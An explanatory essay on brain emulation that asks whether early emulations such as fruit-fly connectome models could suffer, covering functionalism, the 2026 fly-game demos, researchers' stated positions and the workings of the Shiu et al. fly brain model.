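# Why Brain Emulation Researchers Set Aside the Risk of Suffering in Early Emulations

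## Brain emulation, suffering and functionalism

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy the workings of a particular nervous system into software, closely enough that the software does what the nervous system did. Popular writing calls it "uploading" and usually has people in mind, but researchers can so far completely map only the nervous systems of much smaller animals, chiefly the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly *Drosophila*. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some want a brain they can experiment on at will, or a quick way to test psychiatric and neurological treatments. Others hope for AI built on the same plan as the human mind, and a few for a back-up copy of themselves.

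If an emulation works like the original brain, it may also feel what the original would have felt, which may include suffering. *Can software suffer?* (2014) summarises a paper in which Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, asked whether emulations could suffer. Some people who build or defend such models say that at least the early ones cannot. Whether they are right depends partly on what goes into an emulation and partly on what a mind is.

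### How an emulation is made

Researchers usually start by recording a living animal's neurons with electrodes, or with fluorescent molecules that brighten when a neuron is active. Sometimes they also switch chosen neurons on or off to see which others respond. They use the recordings to set the values in the model and later to check what the model does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. They put the best results at about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half of the nervous system in *C. elegans*.

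Technicians scan the brain after death. They fix it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, normally with an electron microscope. At that resolution they can see individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. The cost has dropped from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. Mapping a whole human brain is still far from possible. The largest sample mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which researchers have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 cells.

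To simulate a connectome, modellers must give every neuron a rule for turning inputs into outputs. A common and very simple choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. More elaborate models track the ion channels in the cell's membrane or divide each cell into many compartments. Electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that these rules depend on, such as which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors are on the other side of the synapse. Modellers have to fit the missing values to recordings or infer them from the anatomy, and many can't be determined from the anatomy alone.

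Next the computer runs the network in small steps of simulated time, calculating each neuron's new state from the old states and the inputs. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that halving the step length typically doubles the computation, and that modellers often choose the length by rule of thumb.

Finally, modellers connect the network to a simulated or robotic body, so that sights and smells can drive the neurons and the neurons can drive the limbs. This step can mislead onlookers. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected to a company's claim to have uploaded a fly. It warned that if the body model already contains routines for walking and balancing, almost any signal from the brain model, even random noise, can look like behaviour.

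### Emulation and simulation

The same foundation defines an emulation as "an artificial system built to reproduce all relevant behaviors of another system", and adds that it must do so by recreating what goes on inside that system, at some level of detail. Its example is the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. An emulator for that machine recreates its instruction set and timing on modern hardware, so old Commodore programs run on it unaltered. It doesn't need to model the electrons in the original chips. A programmer could instead watch one Commodore game and write a lookalike from scratch, which might look perfect on screen but would not run any other Commodore game.

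Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, put the difference formally. Let a system have an internal state x, which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and outputs O, which depend on the state through a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state X and rules F and G *simulates* the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It *emulates* the system if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This excludes a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose output rule G compensates for the errors. Read strictly, the definition would probably rule out emulating any brain, because three neurons are enough to produce chaos, and a chaotic system and its copy drift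 apart if their starting states differ even slightly. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

In an example closer to minds, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might write just as the diarist did. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, an emulation would either have the memory or lack it, but the model would most likely make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

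Usage is not uniform. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "simulation" for models that match outputs without necessarily matching the causes, whereas for Linssen and Koene an emulation is one kind of simulation, the kind that copies internal mechanisms. The wider sense is more convenient, since most existing models copy some mechanisms and omit others. Zanichelli and colleagues in fact grade models along seven dimensions:

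- accuracy of the connections
- share of the neurons included
- variety of cell types
- plasticity (how far connections change with activity)
- detail within each neuron
- neuromodulation (the slower chemical signals that alter how whole circuits respond)
- resolution in time

They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, but stress that a model can meet it and still be a poor likeness.

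### Sentience, suffering and nociception

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Pain and pleasure are the standard examples, and Birch (2024) uses them to introduce the subject in *The edge of sentience*. Suffering is experience that feels bad, including fear and nausea as well as pain. Many philosophers write instead about consciousness, meaning experience of any kind. Some authors use "sentience" and "consciousness" interchangeably, but a creature could in principle be conscious without being sentient, for example if it saw colours but nothing ever felt good or bad to it.

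Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by nerves, and it can occur without pain. A land mammal's leg pulls back when its foot is pinched with forceps, even if an injury has cut the spinal cord higher up and the signal can't reach the brain. The veterinary study *Neurological examination of Pacific harbor seal (Phoca vitulina richardii) pups* explains that such an animal has no conscious response to the pinch. The International Association for the Study of Pain makes the same distinction in its definition of pain, which the review *Pain Perception and Modulation* reprints. It defines pain as an unpleasant experience that can't be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. By that standard, a model whose damage-sensing neurons fire at the right moments has matched an animal's nociception, but this doesn't establish whether the model feels anything.

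### Functionalism and its versions

That separate question depends on what makes a state painful. According to functionalism, it is what the state does, not what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* gives the example of a mousetrap, which can be wood or steel as long as it catches mice in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) offers a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of neural activity plays this role. On this account, if something made of silicon played the same role in another creature, that creature would be in pain too.

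The usual argument for the view starts from animals. Schwitzgebel (2026) writes in *AI and Consciousness* that octopuses plausibly feel pain and their nervous systems are very unlike ours, so pain cannot depend too closely on the details of human neurons.

Functionalists disagree about how much of the causal pattern has to match. On a coarse version, only broad roles matter, so a state that registers damage, drives the animal away from the source and teaches it to stay away would count as pain, whatever circuits produced it. Schwitzgebel sees something like this as the natural spirit of functionalism, and thinks big-picture relationships are more likely to matter than an exact match with human wiring. A common objection is that too many things can fill such broad roles, including, in the philosopher Ned Block's example, the economy of Bolivia.

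A fine-grained version of functionalism counts organisation down to the level of neurons. Its best-known statement is *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995). Chalmers defines a functional organisation by a number of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. Chalmers's principle is that any system sharing a conscious being's organisation, in enough detail to determine how the system is disposed to behave, has exactly the same kind of experiences. For a brain, Chalmers thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough and a coarser level might be.

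This principle gives only a sufficient condition for experience, so a model that falls short of the neuron-by-neuron match might still feel something. Ruling that out takes the stronger claim that feeling requires the match. That claim would deny feelings to creatures whose states share the rough causal pattern of ours but not the detail.

Computational functionalism holds that running the right program is enough to have a mind. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a mind works like a table of instructions of the form "if in state S and receiving input I, go to state S′ and produce output O". Mental states are then entries in the table, and the same table can run on different machines. Computational functionalism is a claim about what it takes to have an organisation. It leaves open how detailed that organisation must be, so it is compatible with both the coarse and the fine version.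 A functionalist can also reject it, for instance by holding that the program must be connected to real sensors and a real body.

The three views give different answers in a simple case. Suppose a programmer writes a few hundred lines of code that simulate a creature with a variable named "damage". The variable rises when the creature touches something hot, which makes the creature move away and avoid the spot afterwards. Someone who holds the coarse version with a short list of roles has to take seriously the idea that this is a very simple pain. Someone who requires a neuron-level match can dismiss it, since nothing in the program corresponds to any neuron. A computational functionalist would accept it as pain if this is the right program, even though the heat and the creature exist only inside a laptop.

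### Grain and substrate independence

Grain is the level of detail at which one describes what a system does. Every brain has an organisation at many grains. Chalmers remarks that one could even treat it as a system of two parts, one per hemisphere. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, which run from whole functional modules through networks of spiking neurons, the electrical state of membranes and the concentrations of chemicals and proteins, down to single molecules and quantum interactions. Most of the experts they polled at their 2007 workshop thought that emulating a brain would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking networks (level 4) and metabolic chemistry (level 6).

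Brain emulation assumes that there is some level below which the details stop mattering, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Computers have this property because the logic of a program does not depend on the exact currents in the chip. But in a turbulent fluid, nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. If brains were like this, emulation would not be feasible.

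In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks how closely a "perfect" functional duplicate of a brain would have to match its timing, and replies that the question is badly posed because a process that takes a millisecond longer is already slightly different. Functional similarity comes in degrees, so any claim that two systems have the "same organisation" has to specify a level of detail. That level matters for whether an early emulation could feel anything. If feeling depends on the broad activity of circuits, a model with very crude neurons might have it. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that feeling depends instead on chemistry inside the cell, in which case a model that simulates nothing finer than spikes would lack it however well it behaved.

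Substrate independence is the claim that the same organisation would produce the same mind in any material that can carry it. The claim could therefore be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons and similar cells to carry the organisation, as Mogensen observes of Chalmers's principle in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Biological naturalists, who tie consciousness to being alive, are among those who reject substrate independence.

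Much of brain emulation doesn't depend on philosophical assumptions about the mind. A model that predicts how a fly's neurons respond to sugar is useful whether or not it feels anything, and Sandberg and Bostrom say that even an emulation that could fill a person's job would not require strong metaphysical assumptions. They need the assumption that different physical systems can have the same mental state, but only for an emulation with experiences of its own. Anyone who hopes to survive as software needs it too.

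### The four grounds

People who say early emulations cannot suffer give one or more of four reasons, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

- The models are too crude to feel anything, which is a matter for tests of what they contain and how well they reproduce the activity of living brains, together with some view of which omissions count.
- Worms and flies do not feel, so even a faithful copy of one would not, and the evidence for or against this has to come from experiments on the animals.
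- A simulation of a brain represents pain without instantiating it, that is, without any pain actually occurring, and this claim stands or falls with philosophical argument about minds and computation.
- Emulations that could suffer are decades away and can wait, which is a prediction, and the evidence for it consists of forecasts, surveys of experts and the record of how fast the work has gone so far.

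## What emulation researchers have said about suffering in their models

The best-known plan for brain emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, leaves open whether emulations would have experiences. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing. According to the Alignment Forum's *Brain emulation roadmap*, they kept philosophical issues off the programme. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published in 2008, lists "mind emulation" as a level of success, meaning an emulation with the kind of experiences the original brain would have had. Sandberg and Bostrom say they will not examine that level, given the difficulties of consciousness. That decision limits the roadmap's scope without implying that emulations would feel nothing.

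That claim appears in newsletters, interviews and comments to reporters, often in a sentence or two. These statements show what reasons people give, but not how many researchers share them. Reporters choose whom to ask, and a modeller who finds the question silly has little reason to write about it, so people who worry about suffering in software are probably overrepresented.

### The fly connectome in September 2026

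On 3 September 2026 the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, Google Research and several partners published MaleCNS v1.0, a publicly downloadable connectome of an adult male fruit fly. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026). It covers the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to the spinal cord, so modellers can follow the wiring from the senses to the nerves that drive the muscles.

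Two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student in computer science at Georgia Tech, showed a simulation of the whole network steering a fly around a glass-walled room in the video game Minecraft. Smith had built the simulation with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026) that some early commenters compared the scene to *The Matrix*, and that one felt sorry for the fly and asked readers to imagine being a simulated fruit fly that can't smell anything.

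On 6 September the software engineer Alex Wormuth posted a project to train the fly network to play the shooting game Doom. Each frame stimulates the model's sensory neurons, and the program translates the resulting activity into moves. When the character takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement, which is meant to change how the network behaves in future. The next day another developer, Jessica Paquette, showed the network playing Super Mario 64, with Mario jumping around and repeatedly bumping into walls. Others soon had it playing the rhythm game Beat Saber and trading cryptocurrency.

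Most of this was harmless fun, but the Doom project raises the worry about suffering more than the others do. On the coarse version of functionalism, a state that registers damage and teaches the creature to avoid it plays part of the role of pain, and Wormuth added a signal for roughly that purpose. Much then depends on whether the network learned anything from the signal, a question Wormuth asked in the post.

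Demos of a virtual fly caused some unease on social media. One Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly and building Roko's basilisk, an imagined future AI that punishes those who failed to help create it. On 14 September, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious". He liked the demos as a way to interest the public in neuroscience, and objected only to people reading too much into them.

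Part of the reply is that most of the demos whose code Mineault could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber demo's creator had said that the model was overtrained on a single track, failed on others and made little use of what the fly saw. Other hobbyists had put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or had trained the connectome itself with backpropagation, the usual method for adjusting artificial neural networks. Mineault wrote that the connectome is irrelevant in those cases. Getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop is still a research problem.

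The rest is about what a connectome leaves out. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the strength or delay of those synapses or the electrical properties of the neurons. In the simplest kind of model, every neuron has the same settings.

Both reasons are versions of the argument that the models are too crude. The point about the demos works well against anyone who thinks an uploaded fly is enjoying or enduring a video game, because if a separately trained program chooses the moves, the moves are not evidence about the fly network. But the network's activity could still feel like something even if it doesn't steer Mario. The list of omissions doesn't rule this out either. Concluding that the model is not conscious because it lacks synaptic delays assumes that delays, or something else on the list, are necessary for consciousness. Someone who thinks consciousness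 depends only on a system's coarse functional organization could accept every item on the list and still be unsure. Mineault may well be right about these demos, but these two reasons are not enough to support a flat denial.

Two days after Mineault's post, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported a more categorical denial in *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026). According to the article, participants clarified that nobody had uploaded a consciousness and that the digital fly has no feeling or consciousness, because the experiments combine real wiring with rules that people designed and so amount to a computational simulation. The article doesn't name these participants beside the claim. Their reason could mean that the invented rules make the model too unlike a fly, or that no simulation ever feels anything. Better data could overturn only the first of these claims.

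The most carefully argued objection to the demos came on 26 September in a personal blog post, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*. Webb (2026) described "moral queasiness" about the games but judged the connectome "unlikely to be sentient", on the view that sentience comes in degrees, with ants only just above rocks. Webb objected to a lack of respect, for two reasons. First, the data came from a living animal, and people who treat a fly's connectome as a toy may later do the same with a cat's or a baby's. Second, software of this kind might be an ancestor of sentient software. Webb did not want the games to stop, and thought it would be absurd to ask for that when laboratories have bred and etherised countless millions of real flies. Because the complaint is about respect, Mineault's rebuttal does not answer it, even if the rebuttal succeeds completely.

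### Advocates who take the risk seriously

Six months before the games, Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up that eventually wants to upload people, had said roughly the opposite of what Mineault said, about its own fly model. On 8 March 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) announced that Eon had run an earlier connectome of a fly's brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and used it to control a simulated body. Andregg called the result "a real uploaded animal" and wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, but that "we take the possibility seriously". Eon was working to give the fly a rich environment instead of a test box. Andregg added that anyone who builds this technology has to care about the beings they create with it, starting at the smallest scale.

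Andregg and Mineault both discuss the simple model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, which Eon used for its fly. Andregg put the fly's behavioural accuracy at 91% and took this to show how much information the wiring alone captures, while Mineault stressed what the wiring lacks. Neither point settles whether the model feels anything, but they incline readers toward different answers.

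Eon also has a commercial reason to suggest that the fly might have experiences. The company sells the idea of uploading, so it would like people to see the fly as more like an animal and less like a program. Still, Andregg's post is fairly candid about the model's limits. Nobody had scanned the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and had to connect the brain to the body by other means. The model also has no plasticity and cannot form long-term memories. Andregg did not use either limit to argue that the model was too crude to suffer, though someone could have, and an animal can presumably feel pain without forming a long-term memory of it.

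Anders Sandberg is not selling a fly emulation and has raised the issue for longer. In April 2014 Sandberg published *Ethics of brain emulations*, which treats the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with real animals. In an interview about the paper, Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg predicted that people would probably never agree on whether software can suffer and would have no easy way to prove it. Sandberg said it was "better safe than sorry" to assume that an emulated animal might be as sentient as the original. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies made the same argument when it introduced a talk by Sandberg in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), saying that we should take care because we cannot know whether emulations suffer.

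This argument works without knowing whether emulations suffer, as long as there is some real chance that they do and precautions are only a modest burden. Sandberg does not apply it to everything with simulated neurons. In the same interview, Sandberg recalled switching off an office computer one evening, realising that this would delete a neural network, and wondering whether that was killing something. The network was simpler than the metabolic networks of bacteria, so Sandberg stopped worrying, but concluded that a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern. A leading advocate of precaution has therefore in effect dismissed a concern because the model was too crude, though only for one small network and with an explicit limit on that reasoning.

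One of the models that has worried Sandberg is Cotterill's CyberChild, which has only 21 neurons in each brain region. Spaun, from the University of Waterloo, has 2.5 million neurons and can do non-trivial tasks. Sandberg still thinks CyberChild is in a sense more meaningful as an organism, because it links many brain regions into a fairly complex network, whereas Spaun is closer to a problem-solver without a body.

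In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018), Logan Collins, then at the University of Colorado, proposed emulating insect brains as a step towards emulating the human brain. Collins rejected integrate-and-fire neurons as almost certainly too simple and asked for models with many compartments per cell, along with hormones, sense organs and muscles. If such an emulation reproduced the insect's behaviour, Collins wrote, it "may very well exhibit some form of consciousness". Collins therefore wanted ethical guidelines while the emulations were still of insects, partly out of fear that people would too easily dismiss a human emulation as not human and run painful experiments on it. Eon's fly and the September demos would fall well short of Collins's technical standard. That doesn't mean they can't feel, because Collins set the standard for reproducing behaviour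 accurately.

Randal Koene, one of the main organisers of research on emulating human brains, sees a further risk in the development process, because researchers would have to choose between candidate models and discard the imperfect ones. In *From Structure to Self*, an abstract for a workshop in Stockholm, Koene (2025) lists the ethics of discarding those emulations among the field's key issues. Koene adds that whether an emulation method avoids harm or suffering depends on basic choices in the philosophy of mind. If the discarded versions could feel, an early, faulty emulation would be a worse case than the finished one, because nobody would yet know what was wrong with it. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed scans of human brains might produce brain-damaged emulations that their makers would have a duty to look after.

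### Functionalism in the advocates' own texts

These advocates have reasons of their own to take suffering seriously, because most of them say openly that a good enough copy would have a mind. Sandberg and Bostrom set out what they were assuming in 2008. Physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, is on their list only as a convenience. The assumption that different physical systems can share a mental state, which they need only for mind emulation, they call multiple realizability. They also need scale separation and several other assumptions about the brain and about computers:

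- Brain activity is computable, or whatever isn't computable makes no relevant difference to behaviour.
- Modellers can work from the parts and their interactions without understanding the whole brain.
- The parts at the chosen level of detail are simple enough to understand, and a practical computer can run them.
- Accurate behaviour requires the brain and some of the body, but not all of it.

None of these assumptions is functionalism itself, though functionalism is the usual explanation of how multiple realizability could be true. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation assumption requires only that the chosen level be enough for one or more of the higher kinds of success, so an emulation at that level could behave correctly and still leave open whether it experiences anything. But they think that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realizability.

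Koene names two assumptions behind whole brain emulation, a suitable level of detail and an unbroken causal chain between a person's mental states before and after, and says that they "align broadly with functionalist perspectives". Collins appeals to substrate independence and says that integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness, lends it credence. The theory is an odd choice because its founders tie experience to the physical causal structure of the hardware and expect an ordinary computer to have almost no experience, whatever it simulates. Collins acknowledges that substrate independence might be false.

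Eon takes the boldest position. Wright reported in the Gizmodo article *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?* that the company expects a perfect simulation of a human brain to be conscious. The company's reasoning was that if a computer reproduces every firing of your neurons exactly, the copy must also have your memories and feelings. Andregg's announcement similarly says that a good upload "should feel like you".

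Many people are associated with these views but haven't stated them in the same documents. Carboncopies names Robin Hanson, Kenneth Hayworth and Koene among the contributors to the 2008 roadmap, and Andregg thanks Hanson, Sandberg and OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm, as advisers. Contributing to a technical report or advising a company doesn't commit anyone to its philosophy, much less to a view about whether the company's fly can suffer.

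Those who do hold the view cannot dismiss the risk by saying that simulations never feel, because then the uploaded person they hope for would feel nothing either. They can still say that present models are too crude, that flies don't feel, or that there is time to address the problem later. Eon would find it awkward to call its model too crude, having just told the public that a very simple model had captured a real animal. But Eon can hold its view about perfect copies without saying that the present fly feels, and Andregg's "We don't know" is consistent with that view.

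### Scientists and philosophers outside the movement

Many people who model or map brains have practical aims and no plans to upload anybody. OpenWorm's Stephen Larson said in Harvard Political Review's *Minds that May Matter* that the closer the model comes to the biology, the better it can serve as "a virtual research animal". Scientists could test thousands of virtual worms with very precise control over each experiment. *Minds that May Matter* points out that if the worms can suffer, testing so many would multiply the suffering. Larson took no position on that in the interview, saying only that a better map from neural activity to behaviour would make a really detailed discussion easier.

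Jeff Lichtman, a Harvard researcher who maps connectomes, thinks pain is part of a broader pattern of avoiding harm, which even microbes show. Asked whether an equation that behaved as if in pain would feel it, he laughed and answered, "My gut tells me yes". He seemed surprised by his own answer. He also said that modellers are "maybe in first grade" even with a single piece of membrane, and that modelling a whole brain was still science fiction. He therefore agreed that the models are crude, but did not conclude that a model could not feel. The philosopher Daniel Dennett shared Lichtman's gut feeling and said that a sufficiently complex model would not differ in any important way from the real thing.

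The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad disagreed with both. Harnad told the magazine that a real waterfall is wet, while "a simulated waterfall is just squiggles." A program turns inputs into outputs by following rules, and Harnad thinks this can never amount to feeling, however convincing the behaviour. Harnad would therefore not accept a successful emulation as evidence for multiple realizability, since it would only behave more convincingly. Sandberg told Live Science that a human emulation that could answer questions about its own pain would start to give philosophically relevant information. Harnad could reply that a faithful copy of a person would say "that hurts" simply because the person would have said it.

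Wright found similar doubts among neuroscientists who study consciousness. Karl Friston of University College London called it "a category error" to infer experience from the simulation of a conscious system. Wright also recalled Anil Seth's comparison with a computer that simulates a rainstorm without getting wet inside. Read narrowly, Friston's remark means that simulating a conscious brain doesn't show that a program is conscious, which leaves open that some such program might be. Harnad goes further and says that none could be. Wright had asked about copies of human brains, so neither Friston's reply nor Seth's comparison depends on flies being simple.

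It is harder to find out what ordinary modellers think. Sandberg, who used to build neural simulations for a living, says modellers have a comfortable habit of assuming that a simulation cannot feel anything because it is just a simulation. Sandberg's explanations are mostly psychological and practical. People who have built a model tend to believe they know everything about it, even though they have to run it to see what it will do. Treating the model as morally irrelevant also saves work and avoids awkward planning meetings, and reversing that judgment later is painful. Sandberg is an insider who wants colleagues to change, and gives no names or numbers. The account is still plausible, and it would explain why the view is much easier to attribute to modellers in general than to any particular one.

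### Who holds which ground

Named support for the four grounds is thin, and most of it comes from outside the emulation movement.

| Ground | Who has stated it | About what |
|---|---|---|
| The models are too crude | Mineault; Sandberg, in one case | Fly models of September 2026; a small network on Sandberg's office computer |
| Worms and flies do not feel | Apparently nobody by name; Webb comes closest | The male fly connectome |
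| A simulation of a brain is not a brain | Harnad; Seth; Friston, in a weaker form | Simulated animals and human brains |
| The problem is decades away | Harvard Political Review | Virtual animals beyond the roundworm |

The gap in the second row is a little surprising, because the easiest way to dismiss concerns about suffering in a fly model would be to claim that flies don't feel. That claim would apply however good the model became, and it is compatible with functionalism. Webb comes close to making it, describing the fly as "probably not sentient", but also places it closer to humans on the scale than a rock is and thinks it therefore deserves some respect. Lichtman and Dennett, who see something analogous to pain avoidance even in microbes, lean toward the opposite view. Other researchers may assume that flies feel nothing and see no need to say so, but their silence is poor evidence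 of that.

The magazine's reporter made the claim that there is plenty of time. The reporter based it on Larson's guess that a virtual fly would take about two decades unless funding rose sharply or someone made a breakthrough, but Larson did not draw that conclusion. Others with similar timescales have drawn the opposite one. Collins expected insect emulations within 20 years and wanted to use them to work out guidelines before anyone emulated a human. Sandberg spoke of dramatic changes "a few decades down the line" and told Live Science that society should look ahead before the technology is perfected. Webb thinks the issues have a decent chance of becoming real within ten years and would start the conversation next year.

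## Are the models too crude to feel? Evidence from building and testing them

The claim that the models are too crude to feel is the easiest of the four grounds to check, because modellers publish their equations and usually say what they left out. The obvious model to check is the one inside Eon's fly, which comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). It simulates 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain under about the simplest assumptions that could work. Mineault explains the approach under the heading "YOLO sims".

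### How the fly model works

The model starts from the connectome, written as a table with a row and a column for every neuron. Each entry is the number of synapses one neuron makes onto another. Shiu and colleagues gave every entry a sign, using software predictions of which transmitter each synapse releases. If most of a neuron's output synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, they treated the neuron as inhibitory and made its entries negative. They treated every other neuron as excitatory, including the about 7% that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which do much more in a living brain than excite the next cell.

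Every neuron then follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule with the same settings. Its voltage v depends on g, a running total of recent input, and the two change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g becomes g + w whenever a neuron upstream fires

V_rest is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV). T is 20 milliseconds (ms) and sets how slowly the voltage follows the input, while τ is 5 ms and sets how quickly the input fades. The weight w is the number of synapses times 0.275 mV, with a plus or minus sign. When v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, drops back to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 ms. Its spike reaches downstream neurons 1.8 ms later.

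Suppose a resting neuron receives a spike from a neighbour that makes 100 excitatory synapses onto it, and 3 ms later a spike from a second such neighbour. Each spike adds 27.5 mV to g. In steps of 1 ms, g loses a fifth of its value each time, and v moves a twentieth of the way towards V_rest + g:

| Time (ms) | g (mV) | v (mV) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5 | −52.0 | First spike arrives |
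| 1 | 22.0 | −50.6 | |
| 2 | 17.6 | −49.6 | |
| 3 | 41.6 | −48.8 | Second spike arrives |
| 4 | 33.3 | −46.9 | |
| 5 | 26.6 | −45.5 | |
| 6 | 21.3 | −44.5 | v has passed −45, so the neuron fires and resets |

The first spike alone would have raised the voltage to about −47.5 mV before the charge leaked away. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through roughly 160 synapses. If the second neighbour had been inhibitory, g would have turned negative at 3 ms and the voltage would have fallen back towards its resting level. The brain simulation repeats this calculation for every neuron.

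Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV, and took the rest from the connectome and earlier studies. They chose this value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 is a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) when the fly tastes food.

### What the 91% measures

The model does surprisingly well for something so simple. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could set off MN9. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only one run out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons, which other researchers had linked to attraction,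 would suppress feeding. The team confirmed this in living flies.

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. For each type, the researchers used light to switch the neurons on in ten living flies and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and 10 of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Predicting "no" every time would have been correct for 87%, because most of these neurons don't make the proboscis lift.

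Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% matched the experiments. Without the large test, the figure falls to 84%. The 91% is almost certainly the source of Andregg's claim of "91% behavior accuracy" for the uploaded fly. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour at master's level wrote about not knowing what the figure meant. It is the share of predictions about taste, feeding and grooming circuits that the brain model got right before anyone gave it a body, not how many of a fly's behaviours the upload performs or how often it acts like a fly. Eon's launch text, which Human Progress reprinted, gives a figure of 95% for the same brain model, which fits the large test alone.

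None of the 164 predictions was about pain. The closest thing to pain in these experiments is a bitter taste, which makes a fly refuse food.

### What the model leaves out

Shiu and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores the shape of each neuron, the different receptors that respond to a transmitter, and gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells. It also has no neuropeptides (small proteins that carry slower messages over longer distances), no neuromodulation and no internal states such as hunger. It treats every neuron as spiking, although some real ones never spike. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) adds that plasticity, learning and hormonal changes are largely missing too.

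Some of these gaps cause errors. In living flies, activating neurons called Phantom makes the fly extend its proboscis. Phantom is probably inhibitory, and Shiu and colleagues suspect it works by silencing another inhibitory neuron that normally holds feeding back. In the model, no neuron fires without input, so Phantom has nothing to silence and activating it has no effect. The model also misses the role of Usnea, another type of neuron in the feeding circuit. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the neurons had been silenced, so Usnea may act through neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

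The one clearly aversive effect in the model, bitter taste suppressing feeding, also depends on a single assumption about glutamate. Glutamate can either excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and Shiu and colleagues had to pick one for the whole brain. They chose inhibition, which has good experimental support. When they tried excitation instead, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding.

As with Mineault's list, these omissions are evidence against feeling only if feeling requires one of them. The best candidates are probably internal state and neuromodulation. Eon Systems notes that hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience all change how a real fly responds to the same stimulus, but a hungry fly and a full one would be identical in the model.

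### What Eon's body adds

Eon put this brain model into a loop with a virtual body. The loop has four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, stimulate matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The program reads a handful of descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions about steering, speed, grooming and feeding.
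4. The body carries out the instructions, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

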